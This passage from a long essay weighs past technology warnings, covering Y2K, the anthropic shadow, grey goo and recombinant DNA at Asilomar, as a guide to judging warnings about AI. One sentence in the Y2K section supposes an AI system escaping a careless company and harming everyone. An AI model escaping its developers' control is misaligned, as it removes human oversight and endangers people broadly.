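In this example, 91 per cent of warnings are false alarms, yet a warning still raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5 per cent to 8.7 per cent. Of the 480 technologies that nobody warned about, only 5 are dangerous, or about 1 per cent. Warnings can therefore deserve attention even when most of them are wrong.

The probability depends heavily on how often people warn about harmless things. It would stay at 5 per cent if they warned about 90 per cent of harmless technologies too, but would rise to 32 per cent if they warned about only 10 per cent. To estimate this share, we need to know how many harmless technologies caused no alarm, and neither Lewis nor Palladium counts them.

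The 4.5 per cent from Laplace's rule describes technologies that people had warned about, so it already takes the existence of a warning into account. Raising it because somebody has issued a warning would count the same evidence twice, which is an easy mistake to make.

Both calculations treat all warnings alike, but evidence about the particular technology can matter much more than the record of past warnings. If a test result were 20 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a harmless one, it would raise an estimate of 8.7 per cent to about 65 per cent. Such a result is worth taking into account even though past false alarms are a reason to begin with a low estimate.

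### The Year 2000 bug

Warnings about the Year 2000 computer bug are the best-known candidate for a self-defeating warning, one whose prediction fails because people acted on it. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, some forecasters expected severe economic damage, and a few expected the end of the world as we know it. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and other estimates reach $500 billion.

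Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported on 1 January that some bus ticket machines had jammed in Adelaide and Hobart, and that a South Korean court had summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. It described the repairs as perhaps the biggest reason for the calm. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, agreed, and thought that without the repairs world trade would have suffered seriously and many people might have died. About 4 per cent of the failures that did occur significantly interrupted services.

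The economist John Quiggin believed that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence, in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005), comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British group, Taskforce 2000, told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet the computers in these countries kept working, and unprepared schools and small businesses had few problems. If repairs had prevented a disaster, we would expect one where people had not made them.

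Umpleby replies that Italy was better prepared than it looked. Multinational companies had been helping Italian utilities for some time, apparently without the government's knowledge. When the national coordinator began to check, the utilities told him, "It's been fixed." In Russia and Ukraine, American and European organisations helped engineers repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power plants by hand. Late starters also learned from early ones which devices to replace. The Conversation adds that software patches distributed worldwide protected people who had done nothing themselves.

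Quiggin had responded to a similar argument by asking why Australia shouldn't have relied on other countries' work if Italy could. That is a reasonable question about Australia, but not every country could have done this, because somebody had to do the work first. His stronger point is that such easy borrowing contradicts the official account, in which safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices.

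The timing of the failures also supports him. Many computers calculate with future dates, and for many organisations the 2000 financial year began in 1999. The consultancy Gartner therefore expected 35 per cent of failures in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999. Repairs may explain part of this, since engineers dealt with electricity and telecommunications first. Still, surveys before the new year found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had glitches that the public had hardly noticed. The bug was real, but most companies could fix its effects after they appeared, which Quiggin calls "fix on failure".

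The Year 2000 warnings were probably part self-defeating and part false alarm. Early work on critical systems very likely prevented some serious failures. Fears about the chips embedded in lifts, vehicles and factory equipment were greatly exaggerated, and even Umpleby reports that fewer of these chips were vulnerable than feared. The alarm also continued after the evidence for it had weakened. By November 1999 the American government had reason to expect very few significant disruptions anywhere, but the press showed little interest because, reporters explained, good news was not newsworthy.

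Investigators can distinguish a prevented disaster from a false alarm by comparing people who acted with people who didn't, as Quiggin did, but they need to check whether the second group benefited from the first group's work. They can test this more directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and seeing what breaks. Repair teams can also record what they find. If a team inspected 10,000 devices and found only three that would have failed dangerously, the danger from those devices was small.

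Evidence about whether precautions were needed has to be collected at the time, and governments had little reason to collect it. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion preparing for Y2K and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. Without better evidence, officials and sceptics can keep disputing whether a quiet outcome shows that the precautions worked or that they were pointless. The same dispute will arise if AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows. It may be harder to settle, because a system that escaped from one careless company could harm everyone, leaving no unprepared group to compare with the prepared one.

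### Extinctions that nobody could record

A list of extinction warnings can never include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes by counting past events. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that, for the same reason, this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not the AI company.)

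If 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, 500 will have one. If only 10 per cent of those survive, 550 planets will still have inhabitants, 50 that survived an eruption and 500 that had none. Only one in eleven of the inhabited planets will then have an eruption in its past, although the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. If no planet could survive an eruption, the remaining inhabitants would find none in their past, even if eruptions were common. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) described this effect and used it to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

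Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in their 2005 paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They reasoned that if cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most intelligent species would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

Others have applied the idea to the Cold War. *We live in the luckiest timeline* points out that we could not be living in a world that nuclear war had obliterated. A commenter replied that the worst of those near misses would have killed perhaps a quarter of humanity, leaving billions of people to record it. The same reply applies to famine, oil shortages and nearly everything else on Lewis's list. People would have survived those disasters and noticed them, so the anthropic shadow does not excuse the predictions.

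The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument even for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors tend to have quiet histories. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose a planet's record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, or one in eleven. If *p* is the true chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of exactly this record is

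*p*² × (1 − *p*)²⁰ × 0.1²

The last term, the chance of surviving both eruptions, does not depend on *p*, so it cancels when we compare two values of *p*. The record is about 5,000 times as probable if *p* is one in eleven as if *p* is one in two. The inhabitants should therefore trust the frequency they observe, as they would with a coin.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout its history and would have seen any eruption that ended life there. She and an Earthling have the same records, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk. The Earthling could not have seen a fatal eruption in his planet's past, but this doesn't change what his evidence supports.

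*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, uses a version of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. The player should keep that gun for a second round, because a player who keeps the same gun starts with about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about one in 1,000. The essay finds that the anthropic shadow, which would make survival uninformative, can return if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, but it calls that choice of comparison arbitrary.

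These criticisms are convincing, so humanity's survival does count against warnings of extinction, but how much depends on the length of the record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses our species' long survival to limit the estimated risk from natural causes. According to Thomas, surviving 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If they carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving this long. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 92 per cent, only about twice as high. Our survival is therefore weak evidence for the lower nuclear risk, and the few years since powerful AI systems appeared provide almost no evidence about the risk from AI.

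People can learn about smaller disasters more easily because they can study both those that happened and those that did not. A record without disasters is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of famine or financial collapse, even if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. The same reasoning applies to warnings. A precaution is worth taking if

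probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

If a warning has an 8.7 per cent chance of being true, as in the earlier example, and the harm would cost $100 billion, a $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would have an expected saving of about $4.3 billion. So the precaution is worthwhile, even though the warning is more than 90 per cent likely to be false.

For a company facing the Year 2000 bug, repairs could be worth paying for even if failure was very unlikely. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1 per cent of operating revenue, while failure could mean bankruptcy. A company that stood to lose a year's revenue should have paid 1 per cent of it for a complete repair if it thought the chance of failure was above 1 per cent. But if staff could correct a payroll error in an afternoon, it was cheaper to wait and fix the error if it occurred. Quiggin therefore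 favoured repairing critical systems vigorously and watching the rest for problems.

Managers and officials often consider the risks to themselves instead of the risks to society. In 1999 they risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped Y2K repairs and a computer failed, but almost nothing if they overspent. These incentives lead to too much precaution even if everyone is honest. Quiggin suggests appointing official sceptics, like the Catholic Church's former "Devil's Advocate", who presented the evidence against candidates for sainthood.

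A serious objection to the rule is that it can justify acting on any fear if the imagined loss is large enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and counting future generations makes the number far larger. Anyone can invent a scenario and claim that its probability is at least one in a billion.

Precautions can also do harm. Lewis thinks rules based on exaggerated fears of AI will stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. If we count remote chances of catastrophe from a technology, we also have to count remote chances of catastrophe from doing without it, such as a plague that better medicine would have stopped. If a danger is purely invented, we can usually invent an opposite one just as easily, and then neither gives us a reason to act.

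The rule also requires evidence that the precaution works. A ban that rivals would ignore might remove hardly any of the risk, however large the possible loss. Money is limited too, so spending on a speculative danger has to be weighed against spending on better-supported ones. Quiggin draws the related lesson that precaution should not aim to reduce a risk to zero, since removing the last part may cost more than removing all the rest.

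These replies work less well when the probability is extremely small and the loss is enormous. Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of when multiplying the two stops being a sensible guide. But the people who warn about AI mostly claim much larger probabilities. Evan Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10 per cent within ten years, which is about the chance of rolling a total of nine with two dice. If that estimate is right, it justifies large precautions without any reasoning about one-in-a-billion risks, and people who reject it have to explain what is wrong with the evidence.

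## Case study: self-replicating nanotechnology

Joy took the idea of grey goo from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), and engineers have since worked through its physics in unusual detail. Two of Joy's claims about nanotechnology had deadlines that have now passed. We can therefore judge this warning on evidence about the technology itself rather than on the record of other warnings.

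### How one machine becomes a trillion tonnes

Drexler imagined the assembler as a factory smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of a box that supports a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions from a tape. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm moves each molecule into place, where it bonds chemically to the unfinished product. If the tape describes the assembler and all its equipment, the product can be another assembler.

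Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a complete replicator and assumed it could place a million atoms per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy would make copies too, so one replicator would become 2ⁿ after *n* rounds.

| Rounds | Time | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 68.7 billion | 1.6 milligrams |
| 65 | 18 hours | 4 × 10¹⁹ | About a tonne |
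| 105 | 29 hours | 4 × 10³¹ | About a trillion tonnes |

The masses are calculated from a weight of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms per billion atoms. Self-replicating nanomachines could build at most roughly a trillion tonnes from all the carbon in living things.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes unlimited materials and energy. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals. To become grey goo, it would have to find what it needs outdoors and digest anything from leaves to fur. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, about as quickly as Drexler's replicator copies itself, but they have not consumed the planet, partly because each kind can digest only certain things.

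### What would slow the goo down

Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), which appeared in the same month as Joy's essay, was a first attempt to calculate these limits. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas assumed very fast machines, including one that copies itself in 100 seconds and could in theory convert the biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours, and then asked what would limit them.

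Distance would do little to slow the spread of replicators. They would need about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from one place, but someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

Energy matters more, because radioactive decay in ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas Freitas estimated that working nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The goo would therefore have to consume mainly plants and animals, which contain both carbon and chemical energy. It would also need rarer elements. Existing designs required far more sulphur than living things contain, and the shortage could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build.

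Waste heat sets the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. If the final doubling took less than about 12 days, the Earth's average surface temperature would pass the boiling point of water, and the replicators' food would boil. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would need some 20 months. Freitas thought that even this much warming would be detectable, and a faster attack would be easier to notice because it would produce more heat. If the replicators were very slow, plants might grow back as quickly as the machines ate them.

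The 20-month estimate depends on the assumed energy requirement of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that near-perfect chemistry might need only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient. That is a fair reply about early machines, but it doesn't rule out later ones reaching that efficiency.

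Freitas concluded that monitoring could detect grey goo early enough for people to deploy defences, provided somebody had built them beforehand. He also thought that machines able to consume the whole biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, whereas Joy had feared "a simple laboratory accident". Freitas and Merkle later argued against relinquishment because defences would be needed. They expected a ban to fail, and to hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop those defences.

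### Smalley against Drexler

All of this assumes that someone can build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought nobody could. In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" (*Scientific American*, 2001), he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's robots.

Smalley had two objections to a machine that picks up atoms and puts them in chosen positions. The "fat fingers" problem is that the machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and fingers made of atoms would not fit in such a small space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

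Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed. Drexler wrote that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so need no separate handling. He pointed out that enzymes already work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

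Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and that biology has never produced steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machine would have the weaknesses of a living thing if it used water, and would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries" if it did not.

Drexler chose the dry option, a factory in which conveyors would bring molecules together at exactly the right position and angle. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, he argued, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that the molecules would react, but said they would usually react in the wrong way and that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

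Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working method as an implicit admission that none existed, but that does not follow. Smalley had given good reasons to expect great difficulty but had not proved that no suitable chemistry exists, and Drexler had calculations but no machine. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the subject in 2006, was similarly undecided, and called for experiments. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, quotes its finding that properties such as speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

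### A factory in place of a swarm

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that anyone needed self-replicating robots. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he published that year with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that a desktop factory containing many tiny fixed machines would be simpler and more efficient than such robots. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler compared the factory's mobility to a printer's. The factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it would need prepared materials and could not spread in the wild.

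Drexler inferred that nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, and called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". This is a good argument against the risk of an accident in ordinary manufacturing. But Drexler agreed that physics does not forbid a runaway replicator, so his argument is weaker against Joy's other fear, of a person who wants to cause mass destruction. Drexler considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology the chief danger, though he was thinking more of weapons and strategic competition than of goo.

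Drexler had already replaced the self-replicating assemblers of *Engines of Creation* (1986) with a molecular factory in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Joy reread the 1986 book before writing his essay, so in 2000 he warned the public about a design that Drexler had dropped eight years earlier.

### Joy's two deadlines

Joy thought the "enabling breakthrough" to assemblers was quite likely by 2020. Nobody appears to have built an assembler by then or since. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis judged that the nanomachines Joy imagined were still science fiction.

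Joy's claim looks wrong so far, but he predicted only a breakthrough by 2020, and a defender could argue that it may have happened without being recognised. The best candidate is DNA nanotechnology. Drexler wrote in 2006 that researchers could design and make million-atom DNA structures in a working day, and he saw them as a path to molecular manufacturing. Laboratories have since made DNA devices that open, close and walk along tracks. Some DNA structures can also serve as templates for copies of themselves, but only from prepared parts in a test tube. Researchers can also use the tip of a scanning microscope to place individual atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. This is a form of atomically precise manufacturing, though it requires a benchtop instrument that makes a few small devices slowly. If either technique leads to an assembler, historians may date the breakthrough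 to before 2020. Leslie's guess that grey goo was two or three centuries away has held up better so far.

The enormous profits that Joy forecast from molecular electronics by about 2010 did not come. Chemists can pass a current through a single molecule, but manufacturers still make computer chips by patterning silicon, with features that have shrunk to the nanoscale. Phone screens that use light-emitting organic molecules do earn a great deal of money, but each pixel contains a film of countless molecules, not the single-molecule circuit elements Joy had in mind.

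The two failures are connected. Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for "a large incremental investment in all nanotechnologies", so the lack of profits removed one of his reasons for expecting assemblers. Since nobody has built an assembler, we have learned very little about how dangerous one would be.

### Why the American programme went elsewhere

Pethokoukis, a policy writer who favours faster technological progress, suggests that Joy may have contributed to this outcome. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar federal research programme, began in 2000. Pethokoukis says that its supporters originally promoted it as pursuing Drexler's vision but that it never did so, "possibly due to concerns" about the dangers in Joy's essay. If he is right, Joy's warning is part of the reason the danger it described did not arise.

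The timing fits better with scientists having thought the programme unworkable. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* described the problems of fat and sticky fingers in November 1997, more than two years before Joy's essay. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, also before the essay. Smalley, a leading advocate of a national research effort, gave detailed chemical reasons for rejecting assemblers.

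Still, fear played some part. Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field, and gives Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* as examples. Smalley had urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and said the initiative should go forward. The quotation is probably from remarks he made in October 2000, six months after Joy's essay, which are cited in the reference list that the Foresight Institute published with Drexler's letter. In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

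Drexler's account combines the two explanations. He says many researchers had relabelled their work on particles and coatings as nanotechnology because the word attracted money. They could not deliver what the public expected from it, and they did not want to be associated with ravenous robots. So, he says, they dismissed all of his ideas as nonsense, and the initiative's organisers took care to "spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. Drexler has an obvious interest in blaming politics for the neglect of his programme, but Smalley's letters support his claim that the association embarrassed researchers.

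On this account, officials worried about frightened voters and had little fear of the goo itself. Joy's essay may have made it harder for scientists to defend assemblers, but the technical doubts came first, and no statement from the initiative's organisers gives the essay as a reason. Fear could also have strengthened the case for research. Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research imperative, much as Einstein had argued in his letter about the atomic bomb. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that politicians who voted for the funding thought they were investing in Drexler's vision.

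Drexler says that the taboo was centred on the United States, and that Europe and Asia had research of a similar standard. If American nervousness had been the main obstacle, we might expect another country to have built an assembler or come close, but none seems to have done so. This isn't conclusive, because other governments may have copied American priorities, but it makes technical difficulty the more likely main obstacle.

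### The harm that researchers studied

While Drexler and Smalley argued about machines that did not exist, companies were already making nanoparticles, which are extremely small pieces of ordinary materials. Joy did not mention the danger they pose, which comes from their size. A gram of them has far more surface on which reactions can occur than a gram of coarser powder, and the smallest can reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot.

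The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, had been calling for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles since mid-2002, according to its announcement, *Nanotech* (2004). In January 2003 it published an 80-page report, *The Big Down* (2003), that went further. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group wanted to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials and shut down all research and development on molecular manufacturing. It also reported that people in the industry found the group's questions important but its recommendations misguided. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* quotes the group as saying that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed", even in the laboratory.

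The two demands rested on very different evidence. The proposed ban on molecular manufacturing concerned a hypothetical technology, while the moratorium on nanoparticles concerned products that people were already making and selling. The group complained in *Size Matters!* (2003) that these products had not been tested for their effects on health and the environment. It did not rely on grey goo to support either demand. In Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, the group's director, Pat Mooney, said that "green goo" was the greater threat because living material already replicates, so engineers would not have to invent a machine that does.

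Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. A member of their working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) found many benefits, but called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment and recommended regulation to control exposure. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, claimed that Sainsbury had hoped the report would declare nanotechnology safe, and that it instead vindicated those who had raised concerns. The call for research vindicated them in part, but it was not a finding of harm.

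Some later research did find cause for concern. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly on evidence from animals. The finding is modest and limited to one material, and regulators can act on it by limiting how much workers breathe in.

Joy may have unintentionally helped direct attention to nanoparticles. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, says that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups, including the ETC Group, to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. The ETC Group might well have found the subject anyway, because it already campaigned against new technologies that, in its view, companies sold without proper testing. Hughes's remark is some evidence of Joy's influence, but it does not show that the moratorium call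 depended on him.

When Drexler complained that grey goo diverted attention from serious issues, he mostly meant weapons and economic rivalry, so his complaint is little evidence about whether it diverted attention from toxicity. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, nanoparticle safety was the one issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus was forming. Businesses joined that consensus partly because they feared that the public would reject their products, as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food. Alarm about grey goo may have increased that fear and so given companies a reason to support safety research, even though the research was about a different danger.

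## Case study: genetic engineering and engineered pathogens

Grey goo would require a self-copying machine that nobody has built, but bacteria and viruses already copy themselves, so biologists were early to face the problem Joy described. In 1974, 26 years before his essay, some of them warned the public about their own research and paused part of it while they assessed the danger.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

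In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a virus that carried tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

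In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer or other diseases. Berg and colleagues admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because few experimental data existed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

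About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but now wanted the experiments to resume. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recounts that Watson heckled the meeting because nobody could measure the risks.

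Most participants preferred to resume the work with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and would continue to postpone a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

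The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were mandatory only for research the NIH funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The Asilomar statement said that protection should be greatest at the beginning, and that many of the hazards might turn out "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". The NIH soon came to that view, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. By 1978 the original rules looked unnecessarily restrictive, and the NIH added a procedure for revising them. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of all studies.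 In July 1981 it exempted that strain altogether. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Berg and Singer, who had both helped to organise the conference, concluded twenty years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the people who had seen no danger were right. Scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident, and nobody had documented a hazard to public health from the technology. Researchers had also discovered that DNA moves between species in nature, so mixing it in a laboratory was less novel than they had thought.

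This makes the original fear a false alarm, at least for ordinary experiments. It is a much clearer case than the Year 2000 bug, because scientists dropped most of the precautions and continued the experiments, and the harm still didn't occur in the years after 1981. The evidence is weaker for the most dangerous experiments, because regulators never stopped restricting those.

The warning was still reasonable. It delayed a few types of experiment for about seven months, and it came with a plan for finding out whether the danger was real. Joy's proposed relinquishment had no such plan and no end date. Berg and Singer think the early caution also helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws, which would have been harder to relax.

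### The fiftieth anniversary

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) wrote in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" appear to have been "greatly overstated". They called the process a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

Commentators disagreed more about the politics. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *Science* that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced distrust, according to an extract from the Center for Genetics and Society. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) is more sympathetic to the scientists and treats their public discussion as a way of openly taking responsibility.

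Cobb also reports that a few weeks before the 1975 conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the public had found out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The news might well have wrecked the agreement, though it would not have changed how dangerous any experiment was.

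The conference also left out biological weapons, which a treaty had apparently dealt with. However, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. While that programme continued, other biologists spent years guarding against accidents that did not happen. The NIH's committee relied on the same treaty in June 1982, when it decided that its guidelines did not need to prohibit using recombinant DNA for weapons.

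About 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. They could not agree on a single statement, so they published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of them. This time they discussed biological weapons at length, but they said little about the origin of COVID-19 or about gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become. Both subjects are bitterly disputed among biologists, so the lack of discussion may reflect what this group wanted to talk about more than what is dangerous.

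### The White Plague so far

Joy worried less about accidents by careful scientists than about a murderous individual. He said it was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The White Plague that Joy feared required both the ability to make a dangerous pathogen and a person or small group who would use it.

In 2002, two years after Joy's essay, researchers at Stony Brook, in New York state, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox. Critics objected that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which had been eradicated. Both teams were small, as Joy had expected. But he had also written that "knowledge alone" would be enough, and these were professional virologists with well-equipped laboratories.

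No known attacker has killed anyone with an engineered pathogen. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group in the past fifty years appears to be the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The anthrax was a natural strain. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person can carry out a biological attack, but Ivins had decades of training and access to a government laboratory.

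Others have tried biological attacks and mostly failed. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths, and it killed people with the chemical sarin instead. The biological attacks that did cause mass deaths, Japan's against China in the 1930s and 1940s, were carried out by a state with a large military programme. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no biological attack by one state on another has been documented since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The treaty may be part of the reason, but the Soviet Union broke it for years without using biological weapons, so other things must have restrained governments too.

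Accidents have done more harm than attackers.

| Accident | Pathogen | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return of an old influenza strain, 1977 (laboratory or vaccine-trial origin suspected) | Influenza | Perhaps 700,000 deaths |
| Birmingham, England, 1978 | Smallpox | One death |
| Military site at Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax | At least 66 deaths |
| Laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–04 | SARS | One death |
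| Vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Brucella | More than 10,000 infections |

None of these pathogens is known to have been genetically engineered. The most important case is the 1977 influenza. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950 and had probably been kept in a freezer since then. If so, a human mistake with an ordinary virus had already killed hundreds of thousands of people before Joy wrote his essay. Neither the Asilomar scientists nor Joy paid much attention to that kind of mistake.

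This record counts against the idea that engineered plagues would soon be common, but not strongly against the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the chance of an engineered attack that killed millions had been 1 per cent each year since 2002, the chance of none in the 24 years to 2026 would still be about 79 per cent.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on forecasts, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall "within a six-month period starting no later than Dec 31 2020". By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

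Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people could cause a biological catastrophe. Besides terrorists, he worried about lone individuals with the mindset of computer virus writers, and he doubted that any regulation could reliably stop them. Pinker replied that people overestimate the odds of a disaster they can easily imagine. Rees was not an expert in biology, and he later said that some colleagues who knew more had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did (quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*).

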